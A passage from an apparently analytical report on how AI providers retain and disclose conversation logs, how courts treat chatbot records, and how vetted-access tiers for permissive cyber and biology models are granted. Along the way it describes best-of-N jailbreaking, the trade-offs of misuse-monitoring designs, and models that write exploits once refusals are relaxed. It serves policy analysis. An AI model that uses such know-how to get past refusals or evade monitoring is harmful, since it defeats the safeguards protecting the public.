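OpenAI keeps abuse logs on business customers who use its API for 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, answers and the results of its automated classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. A freelancer with an ordinary ChatGPT account has less protection, because OpenAI keeps those conversations until the user deletes them and then normally takes up to 30 days to remove them.

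Anthropic also removes a business customer's deleted conversations within 30 days. But if its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to consumer accounts. A reporter who asks about nerve agents or phone hacking is more likely than most people to set off a classifier, so Anthropic may keep records of the most sensitive investigations longest.

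Anthropic applies stricter rules on who may read the log for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, automated systems have flagged it, and each access is entered in a record that the reviewers can't alter. These controls work well against a curious employee, but they don't help against a court order or managers who decide to change the rules.

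The companies can also go to the police without an order. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may refer a conversation to the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier without telling the police, and it promised to loosen its criteria for referrals. A lower threshold may save lives, but it will also produce more false alarms. A newsroom reading a violent group's leaked messages could easily cause one.

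### Zero data retention and the most dangerous models

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers. The exiled reporter therefore can't get it with a ChatGPT subscription.

Providers keep some records even under zero retention. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results, which could show that a newspaper's account was flagged on a certain day. US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) therefore makes an exception for images that OpenAI's systems flag, which the company keeps for a person to check. A court or charity that handles such images as evidence shouldn't upload them to a commercial model.

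A provider that keeps no logs can judge each request only by itself. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. Anyone who sees the whole series can tell it is an attack, though each version alone may look like a clumsy question.

Cybersecurity makes this harder because honest and criminal requests can be identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing the code or from someone planning a break-in. When OpenAI introduced a more permissive cyber model in April 2026, it warned that it might limit access for uses it couldn't see, such as those under zero data retention. It raised the same concern about access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is asking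 and why.

The spyware laboratory may therefore have to choose between a model that will rebuild an exploit and a promise that the provider will store nothing. If it chooses the model, it can limit what it exposes by sending only the spyware's code, without the phone owner's name, messages or contacts.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The rule applied even to business customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic describes the 30 days as a minimum because a safety investigation or a legal duty can extend it. Many customers in regulated industries found the models difficult to use on those terms. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted that system with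 Anthropic's rule. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September.

Both systems let customers hold their own logs while the developer's software searches them for patterns of misuse, but they handle alerts differently. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the problem but not the text, and can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sending the alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A bank has people for that, but it would be a burden for a laboratory with four employees.

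Anthropic's design works well when an intruder is using an honest customer's account. But a spyware vendor posing as a laboratory would itself receive the warning that its misuse had been detected, so stopping impostors also depends on Anthropic acting on the alerts.

Providers can also withdraw zero retention. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for it for particular customers after notifying them in writing. Under one version of this change, OpenAI keeps those customers' conversations in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. Under another, which OpenAI can use to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. A newsroom needs someone who will see the notice and stop uploading.

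### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

A court can quickly override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The newspapers in the case wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and feared that deletion would destroy the evidence.

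OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court order hadn't covered ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention, so only people with ordinary accounts lost privacy. A future court could try to order a provider to start recording zero-retention traffic, though that would require the provider to create evidence rather than preserve it.

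Wang ordered a larger disclosure in November 2025. OpenAI had proposed giving the newspapers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, then asked to hand over only those that search terms showed to be relevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed, for use under the case's protective order. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

Removing names and addresses protects most people well enough, but a source may still be identifiable if a reporter's question describes a meeting that only three people attended. The demand for other people's conversations came from newspapers that would strongly resist a similar demand for their own. They had a legitimate need for evidence, as most litigants do, so newsrooms can't rely on the good intentions of whoever asks for the logs. By August 2026, *The Washington Post* was reporting that a growing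 number of Americans had seen their chatbot conversations become public in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

### Heppner, Warner and legal privilege

American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges in different cities ruled on whether these protections cover conversations with a chatbot, and reached different results.

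The New York case concerned Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them.

Rakoff gave three reasons for denying attorney-client privilege. First, Claude isn't a lawyer. Second, the conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on them and to disclose personal data in disputes even without a subpoena. Third, Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, who hadn't asked him to use it. Rakoff found this last point harder to decide than the others, and suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer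 had directed the work. He also rejected work-product protection, because the doctrine covers lawyers' thinking and Heppner had acted on his own.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reached the opposite result. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a lawsuit against Gilbarco, a maker of fuel pumps, which demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand, holding that the material was work product, which a person without a lawyer can also create. A person gives up that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Patti reasoned that using ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs are "tools, not persons".

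The rulings differ partly because the federal rules for civil cases protect material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, while Rakoff was applying criminal precedents about lawyers' thinking. Later civil rulings have mostly followed the Michigan decision. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a federal court in Colorado also found that a litigant hadn't waived work-product protection merely by using a public AI tool, and Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* describes the same split between criminal and civil cases. None of these trial-court decisions binds the other courts, and none concerns a journalist.

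Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Heppner* applies. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* notes that Rakoff didn't rule on closed business systems, and that the confidentiality question could well be decided differently for them. The second reading seems right about confidentiality, since that part of the ruling rested on the privacy policy, but Claude still wouldn't be a lawyer under a better contract.

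Even under Patti's more generous test, anyone in a dispute with an AI company could lose protection by using that company's chatbot to prepare. If a newspaper used ChatGPT to plan its case against OpenAI, it would be sending its strategy to its adversary's computers, and OpenAI could argue that the newspaper had waived its protection.

Deleting the provider's logs wouldn't have protected Heppner, because his documents were on his own devices. Users can also expose their conversations without a court order. Mondaq's *The Claude Transcript Problem* describes how people found shared Claude conversations through Google in July 2026, including a lawyer's question about reporting a suspected ethical violation. The users had created public links without realising that a search engine might find them.

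### Whether source-protection law covers an AI provider

Journalists have their own protections, but legislators and judges designed most of them for notebooks, newsrooms and telephone records. British courts fined Bill Goodwin, a trainee reporter, £5,000 for refusing to identify a source who had told him about a company's financial trouble. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that ordering a journalist to identify a source breaches freedom of expression unless there is an "overriding requirement in the public interest".

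The principle should limit a European government that demands a reporter's AI logs. In *Roemen and Schmit v. Luxembourg* (2003), the same court objected to officials searching the office of a journalist's lawyer to identify a source. An AI provider isn't a lawyer, but officials who demanded its logs for that purpose would also be seeking the source through a third party. Neither case stops the provider from reading the logs itself, because the human-rights convention binds states.

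Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act comes closest to covering an AI provider explicitly. It generally forbids EU governments to make media outlets or their editorial staff reveal their sources, and it extends this protection to anyone who might have the information because of a "regular or professional relationship" with them. A company that supplies a newsroom's AI system arguably has such a relationship, though a court could decide that the phrase covers only people who work closely with journalists. Governments can make exceptions for an overriding public interest, normally with prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. The Act doesn't bind courts in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

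The US Congress passed the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 after the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper. In criminal investigations, the Act generally bars officials from searching for or seizing unpublished work that belongs to someone who plans to publish it. Protection depends on what a person or organization does, so a laboratory that publishes its findings could qualify. Officials can still search if that person is suspected of certain crimes, including some involving classified information, or if someone's life is in danger.

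The Act protects material "possessed by" a person with a purpose to publish. An AI company holds the abuse log and has no such purpose, so the Act probably doesn't protect the log. Prosecutors could serve the company with a warrant, and a judge can forbid the company to tell its customer.

Prosecutors have already used this route with email. In January 2021 the Justice Department obtained a secret order requiring Google, which ran the *New York Times*'s email system, to hand over records of four reporters' email. Google resisted, citing a contract that required it to notify the newspaper. As a result, the government let a few of the newspaper's lawyers know about the order but barred them from telling the reporters or their editors. A newsroom should insist that its contract with an AI provider include the same notification clause and a promise to challenge secrecy orders.

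The department then largely stopped seeking reporters' records, but Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed that policy in April 2025. Prosecutors can again use subpoenas, court orders and warrants to investigate leaks, with approval from senior officials. The department's rules have long applied to records held by telephone and email companies, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI log. But the rules are internal, so a reporter can't enforce them in court and the next attorney general can change them.

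In January 2026 the FBI searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, laptops and watch. It was investigating a government contractor accused of illegally keeping classified documents, and told her she wasn't the target. In February the magistrate judge who had approved the warrant criticised prosecutors for not telling him about the Privacy Protection Act of 1980. He decided that the court, not a Justice Department team, would search the devices for relevant material. Natanson and the *Post* could contest the search because they knew about it. If her notes had been in an AI provider's log, investigators might have obtained them before she or the *Post* found out.

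### Six ways to keep a log

The arrangements below divide the text, the power to read it and the cost of supervision in different ways.

| Arrangement | Misuse it would catch | Who could be ordered to disclose the text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full provider logs | Most kinds, including slow attacks across several accounts | The provider, possibly in secret | Sources depend on the provider's staff and lawyers |
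| Automated flags with no human reader | Known kinds of misuse, and patterns if someone stores the text | Whoever stores the text | False alarms that the provider can't check |
| Aggregate analysis | Campaigns that use many similar conversations | The provider, while it still has the originals | A lone attacker disappears into the totals |
| Encrypted logs with a split key | The same as full logs, but more slowly | The provider and the third party together | A third party that can respond at any hour |
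| Recipient's logs with a professional auditor | Misuse by staff or thieves, if the recipient is honest | The recipient, and perhaps the auditor | Storage, audit fees and staff to handle alerts |
| Open-weight model on the recipient's machines | Nothing, unless the recipient keeps its own log | The recipient | Hardware, and usually a weaker model |

Of these arrangements, full logs make it easiest to find out what a hacker did with a stolen account. If a hacker used the laboratory's account for a week, the provider could see which exploits the model had written and warn the makers of the affected phones.

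Automated flagging software reads each conversation and reports only a category and a severity. If it also discards the text immediately, it will miss an attacker who sends 300 versions of the same request. OpenAI lets customers who appeal share relevant text, so a newspaper that lost its account over a false alarm might have to reveal its investigation to get the account back. An independent reviewer could read the text instead and tell the provider only whether the use was legitimate.

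Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, is an example of aggregate analysis. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, describes each group, drops groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for identifying details. Analysts can read the descriptions without opening the conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find networks of accounts producing search-engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

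The method works much less well on a small access tier. Among 150 journalists and investigators, a group of conversations about one company's safety records might come from a single newsroom. The system would have to either drop the group, which would hide any misuse in it, or show it, which would expose the investigation.

With a split key, two organisations must cooperate to read the log. The provider's software encrypts each entry as it writes the log, and a third party such as a press council holds half of the key. After an alert, the provider explains why it wants to read certain entries, and the council decides whether to release its half for those entries alone. If the council is in a country with strong source protection, an investigator may also have to persuade a judge there.

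When a third party holds half of the log's key, a dishonest customer can't block an investigation, as it could with the customer-held keys in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. But the model still has to process unencrypted text, so a government could try to make the provider copy new questions before encrypting them. Also, if the third party loses its half of the key, nobody can read the log.

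A recipient that keeps its own log gains a legal advantage. When a newsroom holds the text, the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 limits American investigators' power to seize it, and the newsroom will usually know about a demand in time to hire a lawyer. To prevent tampering, the recipient could send the provider a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but stops matching if anyone alters it. An auditor from a press council or bar association could read a sample of entries, and the provider could request an extra audit after an alert.

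An annual audit would find a stolen account far too late, so someone also has to watch the alerts. Small civil-society groups often have no professional body that could audit them, so an intermediary would have to. Spyware on the newsroom's computers would defeat the arrangement, since the thief could read the log there.

A newsroom that runs an open-weight model itself has no provider to log or refuse its requests. Anyone can download the same model, so the newsroom's use adds almost nothing to the public's risk. Small models run on a good laptop. The largest need server hardware that few freelancers could afford, though several newsrooms could share it.

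For a tier that only raises the usage cap, automated flags and a log kept by the recipient should be enough. A split key suits the laboratory's exploit work better, because someone outside the laboratory must be able to investigate it. The appeal court can afford to run its own system for draft opinions.

### A newsroom that investigates its own provider

Suppose a newspaper receives 40,000 pages from inside an AI company about safety failures the company never reported. The newspaper already pays for that company's model, and uploading the pages to it would be the quickest way to search them.

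Uploading documents leaked from an AI company to that company's own model would put them back on its servers. Some may contain wording or hidden marks that vary between employees' copies, which could identify the source. Reports on safety failures may also quote requests for malware or weapons, which the classifiers are designed to detect. Under ordinary logging, a flag could bring the pages to a reviewer who works for the company they expose. Contracts and internal rules may forbid the reviewer from passing them on, but the company wouldn't need a court's permission to look at its own log.

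A zero-retention agreement would help if the company honored it, and so would encrypting the log with the newspaper's key. Both still rely on the company's software to process the text and send back only what the contract allows. A bank can reasonably accept this because the company has little motive to spy on it, but the newspaper is giving the company a strong motive.

A rival provider would be safer because it would not be looking for a leaker among its own staff. But it would still be processing a competitor's secrets, and the investigated company could sue and ask a court for the rival's logs.

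The newspaper should therefore run an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. At about 500 tokens a page, the leak comes to 20 million tokens. If the computer reads 1,000 tokens a second, one pass takes about five and a half hours, so the model can sort the pages overnight. It can also translate them, list the people named and find every mention of a particular test. It will miss some things a stronger model would catch, so reporters should also search for key terms by hand and check each claim against the original page.

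The reporters may still need a stronger model to explain a technical point. They can ask a different provider a general question without quoting the files or naming an internal project, since the name alone might reveal the leak. The newspaper needs no privileged access for this work. The main remaining danger is that someone seizes or steals the computer, so the newspaper should encrypt its disk and keep the computer away from the reporters' homes.

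## Verified-user tiers for powerful models, February to May 2026

An offline open-weight model can sort leaked files, but analysing new spyware may require a stronger model that refuses fewer requests. Between February and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering such models to vetted users, mostly people who defend computer systems. Unlike the grants and discounts for newsrooms, these programmes relax refusals, so their membership rules are the best available guide to whether an accountability institution could get such access.

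### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, along with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it called its most capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's new classifiers were flagging some honest security work, and users whose accounts they had restricted could regain access to the model by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* stated the goal that very few users should ever need to join for this reason.

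Individuals joined by proving their identity. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, they submitted a photo of a government ID, which an outside company called Persona processed. Organisations could request access for their staff, and researchers who wanted a model that refused even fewer requests could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still banned all members from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

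In April OpenAI added tiers for members willing to prove more about their work. Members in the highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. It could analyse compiled software, the form in which programs run, without the source code. Spyware investigators need this ability because spyware vendors don't publish their code.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described a plan to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In September OpenAI gave a count of actual members, which SecurityBrief Asia reported as thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security firms, defence organisations and law enforcement bodies. The number of separate institutions may be lower, since one organisation can have several workspaces.

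By May there were three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Approved members got the same model with looser classifiers, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch had fixed a security hole. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised penetration tests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. The first was for code to exploit a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Without trusted access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program to check whether a site was vulnerable. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused this even with trusted access,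 but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and confirmed that it worked on a test service.

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. An impostor who reached the top level would therefore get a model with few new abilities, but would no longer need to trick it into using the ones GPT-5.5 already had. OpenAI still blocked password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems at every level. The ban on attacking other people's systems depends partly on the customer's word and on monitoring, because the model can't easily tell who owns a website.

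From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on account protection that resists phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems provided it.

### Project Glasswing and GPT-Rosalind

Anthropic itself chose the first members of its access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on 7 April, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Fortune (2026) put the number of unnamed organisations at roughly 40, a figure that some later reports gave for the whole programme.

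Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A bank could easily afford these prices, but they are expensive for a small nonprofit.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more providers of power, water and healthcare. It did so after working with existing members, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

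On 16 April OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery available only to approved business customers in the United States. It named four: the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Access was limited because a model trained to help design medicines might also help someone design a pathogen. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train such models.

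| Programme | Who chose members | Known size | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI, with an automated identity check for individuals | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September | Verified identity, authorised defensive work and value to cybersecurity generally |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | About 50 organisations in April and 150 more in June | Responsibility for software that very many people depend on |
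| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Four named customers at launch, with no published total | Research with a clear public benefit, strong internal oversight and security |

OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, shows how much organisation the last set of criteria requires. An applicant needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. A member of OpenAI's team reviews the answers, and the person applying must pass a government ID check. A pharmaceutical company already has all of this, but a small public-health charity would have to create most of it before applying.

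### Identity checks and differential access

In April, OpenAI rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It says it wants to grant access using clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and plans to automate more of the process over time. Under such criteria, a researcher with no employer would have the same chance of access as a bank. Critics would also be harder to exclude, because an identity check doesn't cover whom an applicant has criticised.

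Under differential access, the opposite approach, the developer controls who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A 2025 proposal sets out how to do this in cybersecurity. The developer assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are and sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in popular open-source software. It then looks for defenders who can use the model securely and whose work matters most to that goal. Low-risk abilities can go to almost anyone, but the riskiest go only to a select few.

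The case for favouring defenders is that refusing everyone wouldn't keep attackers away from powerful models for long. Attackers can steal a model, build their own or use a slightly less capable open-weight one, while honest defenders would have no access. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Project Glasswing gave the organisations with the most important code a head start on repairs.

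The two theories conflict because favouring some defenders means ranking them, and an identity check can't show, for example, whether a bank should come before a water company. The developer has to decide, which OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

OpenAI does rank applicants, however. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against confining these models to a few approved partners, yet it describes tiers based on "trust, mission need, and defensive impact" and gives priority to the financial sector. Eight of the 17 member organisations listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are banks or investment firms. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally, which is a judgement about importance rather than identity.

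An engineer at a spyware company can pass a passport check under his real name, so there is good reason not to rely on identity alone. OpenAI also asks about an applicant's work and security, which gives it a better chance of noticing someone like him. On its application page, it acknowledges that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards.

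But the developer's measure of importance can also exclude useful defenders. Under Anthropic's June criterion, a laboratory that examines 200 dissidents' phones for spyware would rank far below a power company, and it has no widely used code of its own to protect. Yet if it finds the flaw that the spyware used, the phone maker can repair every phone of that model. One example scheme in the 2025 proposal would suit the laboratory much better, because it gives many independent security researchers monitored access to abilities such as writing exploits. Differential access can therefore include small investigators, but only if the developer makes their work one of its goals.

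### Whether an accountability institution could join

No programme's published member list includes a newsroom, court, legislature or civil-society security laboratory. The closest match is iVerify, on OpenAI's list, but it is a company that sells software for detecting spyware on phones. The Linux Foundation and the Allen Institute are nonprofits, but they qualified through software and scientific research. There is no public record of Citizen Lab or Amnesty International's Security Lab, two of the best-known spyware investigators, joining any of the programmes.

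This is only weak evidence that the companies left such groups out, because they haven't named most of their members, and a group that investigates spyware has good reason not to disclose which tools it uses. The published names do show which institutions the companies wanted to present as typical users.

The rules of Trusted Access for Cyber don't exclude newsrooms or courts by type. Either could apply to protect its own network, since the programme covers defensive work on systems the applicant owns. Nonprofits and local governments can also register for help under a $1 billion programme OpenAI announced in September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Daybreak is OpenAI's name for its wider cyber-defence effort.

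Most accountability institutions could qualify for access because they have computers to protect, but not because they check governments or companies. A reporter studying a leaked hacking tool might fit the malware analysis category, but a judge testing an AI company's claims about its model wouldn't fit any category, and neither would a parliamentary committee examining a ministry's use of AI.

GPT-Rosalind is a worse fit, because a newspaper investigating a drug company isn't doing scientific research in the form's sense of the term and would rarely need a specialised biology model. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use to "mission-driven organizations", which could include a pandemic-preparedness charity. That would give civil society more access, but for public-health work rather than oversight.

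### The spyware laboratory's application

The laboratory might find unfamiliar spyware on a dissident's phone and want a model to reverse-engineer it, then reproduce the attack on one of the laboratory's own test phones.

The purpose fits OpenAI's rules well. Members may work on devices they have explicit permission to analyse, which the dissident can give. An earlier version of the rules, in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, permitted malware reverse engineering and threat-intelligence investigations. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse also allows malware analysis that doesn't enable real-world harm. In May the middle level covered reverse engineering the spyware, but rebuilding the attack would probably require GPT-5.5-Cyber, which needs separate approval.

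The laboratory couldn't use the model to break into the server that receives the stolen data, even to find other victims, because it wouldn't have the server owner's permission. This limit is reasonable because a criminal could claim the same purpose.

Permission to examine a phone can also be disputed. When the authorities arrested Boniface Mwangi, a Kenyan opposition figure, in July 2025, they seized his devices. Citizen Lab later analysed traces from them and found that someone had used Cellebrite's forensic extraction tools on his phone while the police held it. Mwangi could authorise the analysis, but a police force might object. OpenAI's approved users include law enforcement bodies, so Citizen Lab could end up investigating another of OpenAI's customers.

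OpenAI also allows only a member's own staff to use the access, and only for internal work. The laboratory wouldn't let the dissident use the model, but it would be examining her phone on her behalf, which may not count as internal work. Amnesty International's *At risk? get HELP* describes such a service, in which people under threat ask for help and the Security Lab may need access to their devices and contents. Sending someone a finished report seems compatible with OpenAI's rule, but a laboratory would be wise to get that confirmed in writing.

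The contract poses more risk to the laboratory than the eligibility rules do. OpenAI can suspend a member "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, which gives little security to a group that might embarrass OpenAI. The laboratory must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the laboratory's access credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. If a government hacked the laboratory's account and used it to attack a company, four investigators could face a claim they couldn't pay. The contract exempts government bodies that can't legally accept this clause, but not charities.

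Anthropic's rules became clearer in October, when it expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* to three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and is open to nonprofits, universities and individuals. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Even if the laboratory had never registered as an organisation, each employee could apply with a photo ID. Because the laboratory examines other people's phones, it might also need Anthropic's separate approval for outside work. Under that approval, it could give a phone's owner only finished results that its staff had reviewed.

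Rebuilding the attack would require the next tier, Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Applicants must provide evidence of expertise and confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. The published categories include security firms, in-house testing teams and government teams, but not civil-society laboratories. The laboratory would probably have to apply as a security firm, which can qualify with a recent public credit for reporting a software flaw. A laboratory that reports its findings to phone makers might well have one. A spyware vendor could also get one by reporting a flaw it no longer needed.

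Under the companies' written policies, the laboratory has a good chance of getting help with analysis from either one, but help with exploits is much less certain. Both companies normally require some data retention for the cyber work.

### Objections and replies

The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, objected to private control of access soon after the GPT-Rosalind launch. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), the group asked who defines a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair access. It noted the companies' argument that restricted access helps manage risk, and reported that experts wanted stronger government oversight. Such oversight could limit favouritism by companies, but would do little for groups that investigate the government.

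OpenAI generally answered the question of legitimacy with objective criteria. It first offered GPT-Rosalind to US customers, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, almost five months after the launch. That removed the formal geographic barrier, but the requirements for internal controls still favour large, well-funded institutions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes a separate academic plan only for laboratories at US universities.

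Others objected to the companies' commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It argued that selective access lets both companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. Under OpenAI's rules, buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. But an AI company has more to gain from pleasing a large bank than from pleasing a four-person charity, and outsiders can't check whether this affects its decisions.

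OpenAI was also accused of inconsistency for criticising narrow access and then restricting its own cyber model. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, quotes a TechCrunch headline to that effect. The criticism is fair for the top tier, but the lower tier was much more open than Project Glasswing because any individual could try to verify their identity.

An objective, automated check can be as unaccountable as a personal decision when it goes wrong. On OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had rejected him although Persona had accepted his ID. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. They later moved the case to a private support ticket. One complaint can't show how often this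 happens. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, which helps with missing documents but doesn't give them a different decision-maker.

Anthropic responded to complaints about the small number of members by saying that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough for general release. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools eventually. In April it also suggested that an independent body might be the best host for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing in the medium term. In October Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, and it reviewed those for the highest tier with the US government.

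## The US government takes a hand in choosing recipients, June to December 2026

In October, Anthropic was working with the US government to review applications for its highest cyber tier. By then, officials had been influencing such decisions for four months. President Trump began his term promising to free AI from government constraints, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper because new models such as Claude Mythos could find security flaws extraordinarily fast. The administration has published little about how it influences access decisions, so much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and company insiders.

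### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
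2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. The public release comes later, on a date the order doesn't set. A newspaper that isn't a trusted partner would therefore have to wait out the government's head start and then the partners'.

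The order doesn't define "trusted partner", but its stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, gives infrastructure companies as an example of a partner. Another part of the order directs officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

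The order uses "agencies" to mean executive bodies, which leaves out Congress and the federal courts. A state court might count as a state authority, but it would get access to defend its own computers, not to examine an AI company. Newspapers and civil-society groups don't fit any of the categories unless they run critical infrastructure.

The order also lacks the safeguards that *Sherrill v. Knight* requires for White House press passes, such as a published standard and written reasons for a refusal. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A rejected applicant might still sue under the Constitution, but would first have to show that the government, not the developer, made the decision.

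Another clause prevents officials from treating the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence. It leaves the government's existing powers under other laws in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

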